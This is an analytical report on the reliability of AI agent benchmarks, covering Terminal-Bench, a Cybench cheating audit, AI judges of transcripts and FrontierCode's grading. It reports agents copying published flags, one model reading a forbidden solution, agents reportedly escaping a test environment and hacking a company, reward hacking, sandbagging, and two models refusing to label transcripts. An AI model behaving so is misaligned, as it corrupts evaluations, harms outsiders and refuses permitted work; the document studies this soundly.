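- In 29%, the limits on time, memory or processing power were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably.

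Most of the gains came from fixing tests that had rejected valid work. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, and these tasks account for almost 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Other repairs made the tests stricter, and some pass rates fell. But version 2.1 didn't remove every false acceptance. Rajan had model judges review 142 passing attempts on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard. The judges marked four as wrong, and none of the repairs in 2.1 addressed those four.

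Buchanan and colleagues found that low-cost model judges often disagreed about which tasks had broken because of outside changes. Rerunning the reference solutions identified the broken tasks, because their solutions no longer passed.

The maintainers now treat repair as continuous. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 more tasks and removed eight, and its version numbers indicate whether old results are still valid. When the first number changes, for example because a task or its time limit has changed, evaluators must run the agents again. When the second changes, only the grader has changed, so they can rescore existing attempts. When the third changes, old scores remain valid.

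## A cybersecurity benchmark rescored from its transcripts

A stricter answer check doesn't help when the answer is right but the agent got it in a way that shouldn't count. This often happens on cybersecurity benchmarks, which ask an agent to find a secret string that may already be on the internet. Evaluators can catch such passes by also grading the transcript for how the agent found the answer.

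### The right string, however obtained

Cybench has 40 tasks from past capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers compete to find secret strings called flags. To find a flag, an agent might have to attack a vulnerable server, break a cipher or reverse-engineer a program. It then submits the string, and code accepts it only if it exactly matches the stored flag. This check is deterministic and almost impossible to pass by luck. NIST examined the logs of 14 models and found that every model tried guessing on at least one task, but no guess succeeded.

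However, the string is the same whether the agent worked it out or copied it, and people often publish solutions after a contest. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages analysing a program, then recognised which contest it came from, downloaded the published solutions and submitted the string it found there. Strings can also leak from the test environment. NIST's agents found one accidentally left in a configuration file.

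### Three prompts, 22 models

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models from seven companies on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, once under each of three prompts. The agents could run code, search the web and read web pages.

- **Baseline:** the prompt didn't mention cheating.
- **Standard:** the prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately, and not to search for the solution or read the string from the test system.
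- **Severe:** the prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the right string.

This produced 1,518 transcripts. The researchers excluded 23 of them, because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without attempting the tasks under the standard prompt.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
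| Passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Attempts that involved cheating, passed or not | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. If only the 132 passes without cheating count as acceptable, the exact-match check accepted 78 of 374 unacceptable attempts, which gives it a specificity of 79%. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two of them without cheating.

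The baseline prompt didn't forbid web searches, and the researchers supplied the search tool. These agents therefore weren't disobeying instructions, but their passes are still poor evidence of hacking skill.

The 26.1% probably understates what the models could do honestly. The audit counted a search for a published solution as cheating even if it found nothing, so some of the 78 passes may not have depended on the search. Other models cheated on tasks they could have solved without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks at baseline but only eight cleanly, so counting its cheated passes as failures gives a score of 35%. Under the standard prompt it passed 20 tasks (87%), all cleanly. An evaluator who finds cheating should therefore block the shortcut and run the task again, if possible, before recording a failure.

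On some tasks, agents do seem to have passed by cheating when they could not have passed honestly. Five tasks had no clean passes at baseline, and they account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes. Agents solved two of the five honestly several times under the other prompts. The remaining three had only one clean pass in 129 further attempts.

### Who checked the transcripts

Dreadnode describes the transcripts as individually audited, but a model did most of the reading:

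1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and classified the agent's actions.
2. A program searched every transcript for suspicious text, such as a contest's name in a web search.
3. Where the program had found something that the judge hadn't, the judge looked at that action again.
4. A human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements, checked the verdicts in which the judge had only medium confidence, and confirmed the actions it had marked as cheating.

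The judge and the program make different mistakes. The command `cat /flag` prints the contents of a file that may hold the secret string. Running it on the agent's own machine is cheating, but getting the target server to run it is the intended attack. The judge can usually tell these apart, while the program can't. But the judge often overlooked a single bad search in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111.

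The researchers didn't test the judge separately before the study. They relied on earlier work on a similar judge, then read several hundred transcripts to find its weaknesses and added the other stages in response. They give no error rate for the finished procedure. A run counted as clean if the judge and the program both found nothing, usually without a person looking at it. Without a sensitivity and a specificity measured on human labels, nobody can correct the 37.1% with the formula used for other model judges.

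Claude was grading six Claude models, so a second judge from another company would have been a useful check. Claude doesn't seem to have favoured them, since Anthropic's models had the highest baseline rate of any company's. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of cheating on machine-learning tasks, includes this kind of check, in which an additional judge agreed with the two main ones on 96.4% and 93.5% of runs. Such agreement makes a bias peculiar to one judge less likely, though it doesn't show that the judges are right.

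### Telling agents not to cheat

The severe prompt cut the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under it, 14 of the 22 models had no cheated passes, and the other eight had 11 in total. Grok 4.20 barely changed, cheating on 12 of 23 tasks at baseline and 10 under the severe prompt.

A blog post by Kouremetis (2026), also titled *Every Model Cheats*, says the warnings increased cheating in four models. The full paper treats these increases as noise. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and even where no cheating occurred, the result changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. The researchers therefore advise readers to ignore differences of four tasks or fewer for any one model. Gemini 3 Flash had a larger increase, from 7 tasks at baseline to 16 under the standard prompt, but it wasn't statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of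 comparisons. The model didn't cheat at all under the severe prompt.

The warnings mainly reduced web searches. Attempts involving web searches for solutions fell from 161 at baseline to 25 under the severe prompt, while attempts involving looking for the string in the test system rose from 15 to 20. The increase is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that warnings prevent this kind of cheating.

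Some agents broke the rule knowingly. Under the severe prompt, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and noted that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, after its own attempts kept failing, it read the solution and used it to get the string.

Evidence from other benchmarks on whether warnings reduce cheating is mixed. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating. Stricter instructions cut its cheating rate from over 85% to as low as 1%. In *BAITBENCH*, neither instructions nor self-review reliably helped. Agents cheated in 56.3% of runs when they had to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and in 55.6% when they didn't. A warning is easy to add, so it makes sense to include one, but evaluators still need to measure its effect on each model.

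Unpublished tasks, isolated test systems and no internet access provide more reliable protection. Isolation also protects outsiders. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

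### Why earlier estimates were much lower

NIST's 2025 review found four Cybench passes that relied on solutions from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues put these at about 0.3% of the logs. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (2026), Stein, Brown and colleagues used Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts and has an AI agent search them for cheating. They found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

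The different denominators explain little of the gap between these percentages. Dreadnode's cheated passes made up 15.4% of all baseline attempts, compared with NIST's 0.3%, and 37.1% of successful attempts, compared with Meerkat's 3.4%.

The choice of tasks can't explain the difference either. Dreadnode used only 23 of the 40 tasks. Even if all 22 models had passed the other 17 without cheating, 13% of their passes would still have involved cheating, about four times Meerkat's rate.

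Newer models may explain part of it. Only one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, appears in both NIST's published results on online solutions and Dreadnode's study. Neither found it cheating, but it passed only two of its 69 attempts for Dreadnode, so its result is weak evidence about the others. NIST found successful cheating in only two models, both among the newest it tested. But neither Dreadnode nor the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran its own cybersecurity tests, found a relationship between ability and cheating.

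Internet access probably matters more. NIST's agents could go online only through general-purpose coding tools, whereas Dreadnode's had a dedicated search tool. Nearly all the baseline cheating (161 of 167 attempts) involved the web. Agents looked for the string in the test system in only 3.0% of attempts, so without the web the total might have been close to the earlier estimates, unless agents had switched methods.

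Dreadnode also used a broader definition and search. It examined every transcript and counted a run as cheated even if the agent only searched for the solution. NIST and Stein and colleagues reported successful cheating that people had confirmed, and both could have missed cases. Dreadnode's baseline also had no rule against cheating, while earlier tests may have had one. Under the severe prompt, 5.9% of passes involved cheating, not far from Meerkat's 3.4%.

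Only the prompt was varied in a controlled way, so how much each of the other differences contributed is unknown. Running Dreadnode's audit on NIST's old logs would separate the effect of the audit from the effects of the models and their tools.

More recent evidence suggests that cheating is common even when the rules forbid it. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's study, the same model's rate was 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe one. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. AISI also regards its figures as lower bounds because its model judge may miss cases.

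### False alarms in 10,000 transcripts

People can't read every transcript of a large evaluation, and asking the agents whether they cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. That leaves model judges, which can read every transcript but also flag agents that didn't cheat.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that AI models catch about 98% of reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) but raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The story is based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which tested AI judges on transcripts labelled by METR's reviewers. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging,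 where an agent hides what it can do. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best judges had caught 80% to 90% of such behaviour at the same false-alarm rate.

Whether most alarms are false depends on how common cheating is. The table applies a judge with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate to 10,000 transcripts:

| Transcripts with cheating | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
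|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (0.3%) | 29 | 1 | 499 | 6% |
| 200 (2%) | 196 | 4 | 490 | 29% |
| 850 (8.5%) | 833 | 17 | 458 | 65% |
| 3,300 (33%) | 3,234 | 66 | 335 | 91% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but when cheating is rare, most transcripts are honest, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms. This judge would produce OpenTools' ratio of three false alarms to two catches if about 3.3% of transcripts contained cheating. Rates that low are realistic outside benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring in about 2% each.

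At a 2% cheating rate, evaluators who cancelled every flagged result would throw out 490 honest runs to remove 196 dishonest ones. If people read the 686 flagged transcripts first, they could clear most of the honest runs while still skipping 93% of the transcripts. Evaluators who only want to correct a score can read even less by checking only passing runs, since cheating in a failed run doesn't raise the score. In Dreadnode's study, this would have meant checking 599 transcripts instead of 1,495, but it would have missed failed attempts at cheating.

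Hall and Thompson conclude that current judges are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not where catching nearly every case is essential. The correction formula shows how such estimates can work. With 200 cheats, the judge flags 6.9% of transcripts, and the formula converts this to the true rate of 2%. But when cheating is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the judge actually flagged 4% of these honest transcripts instead of the assumed 5%, the formula would give about 1%, half the true rate.

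Newer models don't always make better auditors. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they used METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a ranking of current models by how often they game their tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

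These figures support the claim that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models cheat far less than their rivals on this test. They don't show that new models in general cheat less, since the rivals include Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are also recent. Measuring how far OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have improved would require running their older models on the same scenarios.

The ranking may also depend on the kind of temptation. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. Dreadnode's tasks had published answers and gave agents a search tool, and the companies ranked differently. At baseline, Anthropic's models cheated on 44.2% of attempts, OpenAI's on 33.3% and Google's on 21.7%. Those were older models, and the newest ones may well cheat less.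 Running them on the same 23 tasks, with web search and no warning, would test this.

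## FrontierCode: all four kinds of check in one benchmark

On τ-bench, SWE-bench and Cybench, researchers added most of the extra checks after the benchmark was in wide use. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to combine them from the start. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 coding tasks that more than 20 open-source developers built from 36 projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours to build.

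FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's patch. METR asked maintainers this directly about each patch. For FrontierCode, Cognition instead had maintainers write their criteria in advance, and software and model judges apply them to every patch. The maintainers therefore don't have to do any more work when a new model is graded, but the grading can't account for objections that nobody foresaw.

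The agent receives a short task description and the project's general guidelines on tests, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because Cognition wants agents to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

### Six ways to grade a patch

One task Cognition has published comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It must then use this function for every warning in the project.

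The most familiar grader is a set of injected tests. As on SWE-bench, software copies hidden test files into the project, runs them and removes them, and every test has to pass. The tests can call `LOG_WARNING()` by name because the task description specifies that name, which avoids the problem in pylint-4551.

Another grader runs a command, such as the one that builds the program, and accepts the patch if the command finishes without an error. Commands can also check formatting and style rules, or run the project's existing tests to see whether the patch broke anything. They are deterministic and need few resources to run, and most projects already have them.

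FrontierCode also grades the tests that the agent writes. It runs them on the code from before the fix, where they must fail. Lu and colleagues call this a "reverse-classical" check. It catches an agent that submits a test that would pass whatever the code did. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, recommends the idea to other designers. But failing on the old code doesn't prove that a test is any good:

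| Agent's test | On the old code | On the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `LOG_WARNING()` and checks the prefix | Fails | Passes |
| Checks that 1 + 1 = 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Checks that 1 + 1 = 3 | Fails | Fails |
| Calls `LOG_WARNING()` and checks nothing | Fails | Passes |

The function doesn't exist in the old code, so any test that calls it fails there. The reverse check rejects only the test that 1 + 1 = 2. Also running the tests on the fixed code would reject the test that 1 + 1 = 3, but not the one that calls the function and checks nothing. Evaluators could catch that one by running the agent's tests on a deliberately faulty fix, such as a `LOG_WARNING()` that leaves out the prefix. The reverse check works better for ordinary bug fixes, where a test can usually run on the old code and fail because of the bug.

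Scope checks limit what a patch may change. They can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, and they can cap the number of changed lines or files. A model can also judge whether a change stays within one part of a file, such as a single function. These limits are invariants, and they catch an agent that rewrites unrelated code. But a tight cap on lines can reject a correct patch that includes unusually thorough tests.

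Some tasks let the agent choose its own function names and error messages. For these, Cognition built mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit the reference tests to fit the agent's patch. On pylint-4551, such a tool could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with whatever name the agent chose. The edited tests then run as ordinary code.

Mutagent may change the application code as well as the tests, which could repair a fault that the tests should have caught. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests on SWE-bench Verified, they limited this risk by requiring each rewritten test to keep failing on the old code. Lu and colleagues don't describe such a safeguard or give an error rate for the tool.

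Finally, a model judge scores the patch using a written prompt, and the score has to reach a threshold. The judge covers readability, design and the project's conventions. A member of Cognition's team has put the total number of criteria at about 3,000 and estimated that model judges apply roughly 60% of them. That is about 12 model-judged criteria per task, so the benchmark depends heavily on the judges' accuracy.

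### What one failed blocker costs

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed it, or a non-blocker. Blockers include correctness, but can also cover performance or scope. Non-blockers cover matters such as style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise:

score = weight of all the criteria met ÷ total weight

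The table applies this rule to two patches for the jsonschema task. The criterion about multi-line warnings is a real blocker, but the rest of the rubric and all the weights are invented.

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings always reach standard error with the prefix | Yes | 35 | Met | Met |
| The project builds and its existing tests pass | Yes | 20 | Met | Met |
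| The agent's new test fails on the old code | Yes | 15 | Met | Met |
| Multi-line warnings go entirely through `LOG_WARNING()` | Yes | 10 | Not met | Met |
| The new test follows the style of the existing ones | No | 12 | Met | Not met |
| The new function is easy to read | No | 8 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | | **0%** | **88%** |

A plain weighted total would give patch A 90% and rank it above patch B. FrontierCode's hybrid rule, like the one in the refund example, prevents this, but it also wrongly rejects more good patches. If ten blockers each wrongly rejected 3% of good patches, independently of the others, only 74% of good patches would pass.

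The blockers seem to decide most of the result. Cognition reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% across all 150 tasks. Failed blockers therefore lowered its score by 42.4 points, and failed non-blockers lowered it by only another 3.8. Its average passing patch earned about 93% of the available weight. At least for this model, the finer judgments about style hardly affect the score.

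### Attacking the rubric before release

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author has to test the rubric in two ways. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The rubric is too lenient if this works. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that the rubric isn't so strict that it fails correct work. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to pass that the author missed.

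These steps resemble the automated loop of hacker, fixer and solver, except that a person fills most of the roles. Requiring a different valid solution improves on rerunning the reference, and could have exposed the over-strict repair in the KernelBench experiment.

One alternative solution covers only one other approach, and its author already knows what the rubric requires. An author who believes there is only one sensible design may write an alternative that differs only in small details. To help offset this, an experienced developer goes through each task with the author over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher then reviews it. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

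### Four solutions instead of expert labels

In another step, which Cognition calls calibration, the author writes four solutions meant to earn a range of scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric separates better work from worse. Shah and colleagues used a simpler version, with one good and one bad note.

This isn't human calibration, because no independent expert checks the graders' verdicts. Suppose an author writes solutions meant to score 0, 40, 70 and 100%, and the graders give them 0, 45, 65 and 100%. The rubric works as its author intended on these four solutions, but the same person wrote the rubric and the solutions and decided what each should score. The author also knows where the faults are, having put them there deliberately. A model's patch may contain a subtler fault, or a kind the author never imagined.

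Measuring the judges' sensitivity and specificity would require other maintainers of the same projects to mark a random sample of models' patches, one criterion at a time, without seeing the automated verdicts. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison. FrontierCode has deterministic checks, rubrics and adversarial tests, but its human experts mostly designed the graders and didn't measure the graders' errors, so nobody can correct the benchmark's scores for those errors.

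The missing comparison matters most for blockers that a model judge applies. With 12 model-judged criteria per task, marking 200 patches would require about 2,400 verdicts, which is little work compared with the 6,000 hours spent on the tasks. Evaluators could reduce this work further by starting with the blockers.

### Quality or one maintainer's taste?

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed the jsonschema task because of how it handled warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this invented example:

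```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is very large.\n"
              << "Loading it may take a while.\n";
```

Opus instead used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ programmers call `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is very large.\n";
std::cerr << "Loading it may take a while.\n";
```

Users would see exactly the same text. The requirement is a blocker, however, so the patch scores 0.

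Lu and colleagues give a good reason to prefer the first version. The second works today but is likely to cause a bug later, because it relies on `LOG_WARNING()` always printing to standard error. If a developer changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

It is less clear that the agent should have known this was compulsory. The task description tells it to use the function for every warning message. A maintainer can reasonably count a three-line warning as one message, but an agent can also reasonably apply the instruction only to the places where the code prints "warning:", which Opus did replace. OpenAI treated unstated requirements as flaws in SWE-bench, but FrontierCode leaves requirements out on purpose, so its fairness depends on whether a competent newcomer to the project would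 work them out.

Evaluators could settle part of the question with a test that redirects `LOG_WARNING()` to a file and checks that the complete message arrives there. Opus's version would fail, while any design that keeps the message together would pass, even if it didn't match the maintainer's preferred layout. This would show that the criterion measures a real property of the code, but not that the property should be a blocker. In an ordinary review, the maintainer might ask for the change and merge the patch an hour later. FrontierCode gives the agent no second attempt, so a fault that takes minutes to fix counts against it as much as one that breaks the program.

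Other maintainers of jsonschema could help decide by reviewing the patch without seeing the rubric. The blocker would reflect the project's standards if most of them requested the change, but would look more like personal taste if most of them merged the patch. Such disagreement seems to be common, since maintainers in METR's study turned down many human patches that had already been merged.

The Context makes a similar point about the whole benchmark. Careful review makes the maintainers' judgments more consistent and easier to trace, but a different group might choose different blockers and weights. The score is best read as an estimate of whether these maintainers would merge the patch into their own projects, not as a general measure of code quality.

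Over-strict blockers would probably be most common among the hardest tasks, as over-strict tests were on SWE-bench Verified. At launch, Lu and colleagues reported scores on the 50 hardest tasks (Diamond), the 100 hardest (Main) and all 150 (Extended). Opus 4.8 led on all three, with 13.4%, 34.3% and 51.8% respectively. Those averages imply scores of about 13% on the hardest 50 tasks, 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. Some of the hardest tasks may require great skill, and others may have a blocker that good patches fail, so an audit of FrontierCode should begin with Diamond.

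### 81% fewer of which errors?

Lu and colleagues give two versions of the launch post's most prominent claim about accuracy. In the introduction, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, where a false positive is a false acceptance. Later they write that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and they define misclassifications to include false rejections as well.

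If both figures refer to SWE-bench Pro, they can both be right only if false rejections also fell by 81%. The table uses Datacurve's estimates of SWE-bench Pro's error rates and assumes that half of all patches are correct.

| | SWE-bench Pro | Only false acceptances fall by 81% | Both kinds of error fall by 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 8.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct patches rejected | 24% | 24% | 4.6% |
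| Verdicts that are wrong | 16.3% | 12.8% | 3.1% |

In the middle column, total errors fall by only 21%. Cognition may have measured different starting rates, but the example shows why the two versions of the claim aren't interchangeable.

A low false positive rate is also easier to achieve on a hard benchmark. Suppose agents pass 60% of attempts on one benchmark and 15% on another, and one pass in ten is undeserved on both. Undeserved passes then make up 6% of all attempts on the easier benchmark and 1.5% on the harder one, a 75% reduction. If neither benchmark rejects good work, the share of bad patches that pass falls even further, from 13% to 1.7%. Yet a pass is equally trustworthy on both benchmarks. To interpret the 81%, outsiders would need to know which attempts Cognition compared, how many it compared, and who decided which verdicts were wrong. Lu and colleagues say only that the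 figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts.

SWE-bench Pro is also a low bar for comparison. OpenAI found many broken tasks in it, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes repairs to stop agents from exploiting the projects' version histories. A benchmark could make far fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro and still make many.

The reduction in errors doesn't establish Cognition's conclusion that FrontierCode provides the most accurate ranking available, because a ranking's accuracy also depends on how many tasks there are and whether the errors affect all models equally. On Diamond, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. With 50 tasks and five attempts at each, the standard error of the higher score is between about 2 and 5 points, depending on how much success varies from task to task. The 7.1-point gap could be clear evidence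 of a real difference or partly luck. According to The Context, a team member said that a credible interval would need at least 50 runs. More runs would reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty caused by having only 50 tasks.

Outsiders also can't check the claim. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in training, although it lets model developers use the benchmark. This precaution is reasonable, given what happened on SWE-bench Verified, but it also hides the rubrics. Public access to tasks allowed researchers to find the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench. Cognition could share the rubrics and a sample of graded patches with an independent auditor without publishing either.

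### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Although the tasks are private, many come from changes to public projects, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the original patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version separates legitimate internet use from looking up a solution, and gives a score of 0 to attempts flagged for the latter. This adds a check on how the agent got its answer, like the transcript audit on Cybench. The show notes to the podcast episode *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) also mention rubric changes in version 1.1, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the launch.

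The next version changed much more. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, describes tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. These are the scores for eight models, with version 1.1 limited to the 100 tasks in Main:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
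|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, which makes them easier to tell apart. The lower scores partly reflect larger tasks and higher standards, but some of the fall could also come from more false rejections. In the earlier example, raising the number of blockers from 10 to 14 would cut the share of good patches that pass from 74% to 65%, even if each blocker were as accurate as before.

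Small gaps between scores are still weak evidence that one model is better than another. Each model is scored at the reasoning effort (how much it thinks before it answers) that gave its best result. Picking the best of five equally good settings could raise a model's Main score by up to about 2.5 points by chance, more than the 1.3 points that separated the top two models on version 1.1. The models also run in different scaffolds (the software around the model), including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so the scores depend partly on that software.

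Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. Users would generally want this, but the rule is close to what OpenAI treated as a flaw in sympy-18199, whose tests covered faults that the description didn't mention. The two cases differ only if the code gives the agent enough reason to look for the other faults, and someone has to judge that separately for every task.

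Cognition also examined the reference solutions more closely, and often found that the projects' own patches missed unusual cases. The reference solution differs from the project's merged patch in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in version 1.0. An AI agent auditing one task found a security hole in the project's code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a person confirmed it. A merged patch is therefore an unreliable reference solution even when it passes every test, and an agent that copies one may now fail.

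Cognition competes on its own benchmark, so it has an interest in the results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised its new coding model with a score on FrontierCode 1.1 within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost. On Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition doesn't control, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Epoch AI also lists FrontierCode results, but it takes them from Cognition's data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

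SWE-2 then dropped from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, and Cognition published the result. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1, 6.2 on version 2.0 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4, another organisation's benchmark. Cognition's training therefore helped about as much on new tasks and on the outside benchmark as on version 1.1, which is evidence that SWE-2 did not drop because Cognition had tuned it to the older tasks.

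## Do separate checks fail separately?

The ten blockers in the FrontierCode example would pass 74% of good patches if their errors were independent, and 97% if they all rejected the same 3%. Overlap is useful in that case, but it is harmful when graders wrongly accept the same bad work, because evaluators add layers to catch what other layers miss. Experiments on software in the 1980s and on language models since 2025 have found much more overlap than independence predicts.

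### Two graders, two rules

Suppose grader A wrongly accepts 20% of unacceptable outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable ones, while grader B wrongly accepts 25% and wrongly rejects 15%. An evaluator can accept an output only when both graders pass it, or accept it when either one does.

| Rule and error | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass: false acceptance | 20% × 25% = 5% | 20% |
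| Both must pass: false rejection | 1 − 90% × 85% = 23.5% | 15% |
| Either may pass: false acceptance | 1 − 80% × 75% = 40% | 25% |
| Either may pass: false rejection | 10% × 15% = 1.5% | 10% |

When an output must pass both checks and their errors overlap fully, adding B is worse than using A alone. B catches no bad output that A misses, and it raises false rejections from 10% to 15%. This rule works best with checks that wrongly accept different bad outputs and wrongly reject the same good ones.

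Checks A and B fail independently if, among unacceptable outputs, B is as likely to accept the ones A accepted as the ones A rejected. Two accurate graders will agree on most outputs because both are right, so a high agreement rate isn't evidence that their errors overlap.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several people separately write programs for the same task and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap model-written code has revived interest in the method. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

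Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

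Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Programs written in different states still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so chance would rarely have produced even one shared failure.

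Some programmers made the same mistake when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. An angle of either 0 or 180 degrees indicates a line, but they checked for only one of the two. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the second's inputs. Other joint failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. Graders could likewise accept the same bad output for different reasons, such as a loose text match in one and a vague criterion in the other.

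### The replies

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students argued that the experiment reflected a casual programming process, weak acceptance tests and a small task. They expected most of the faults to disappear with better methods. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

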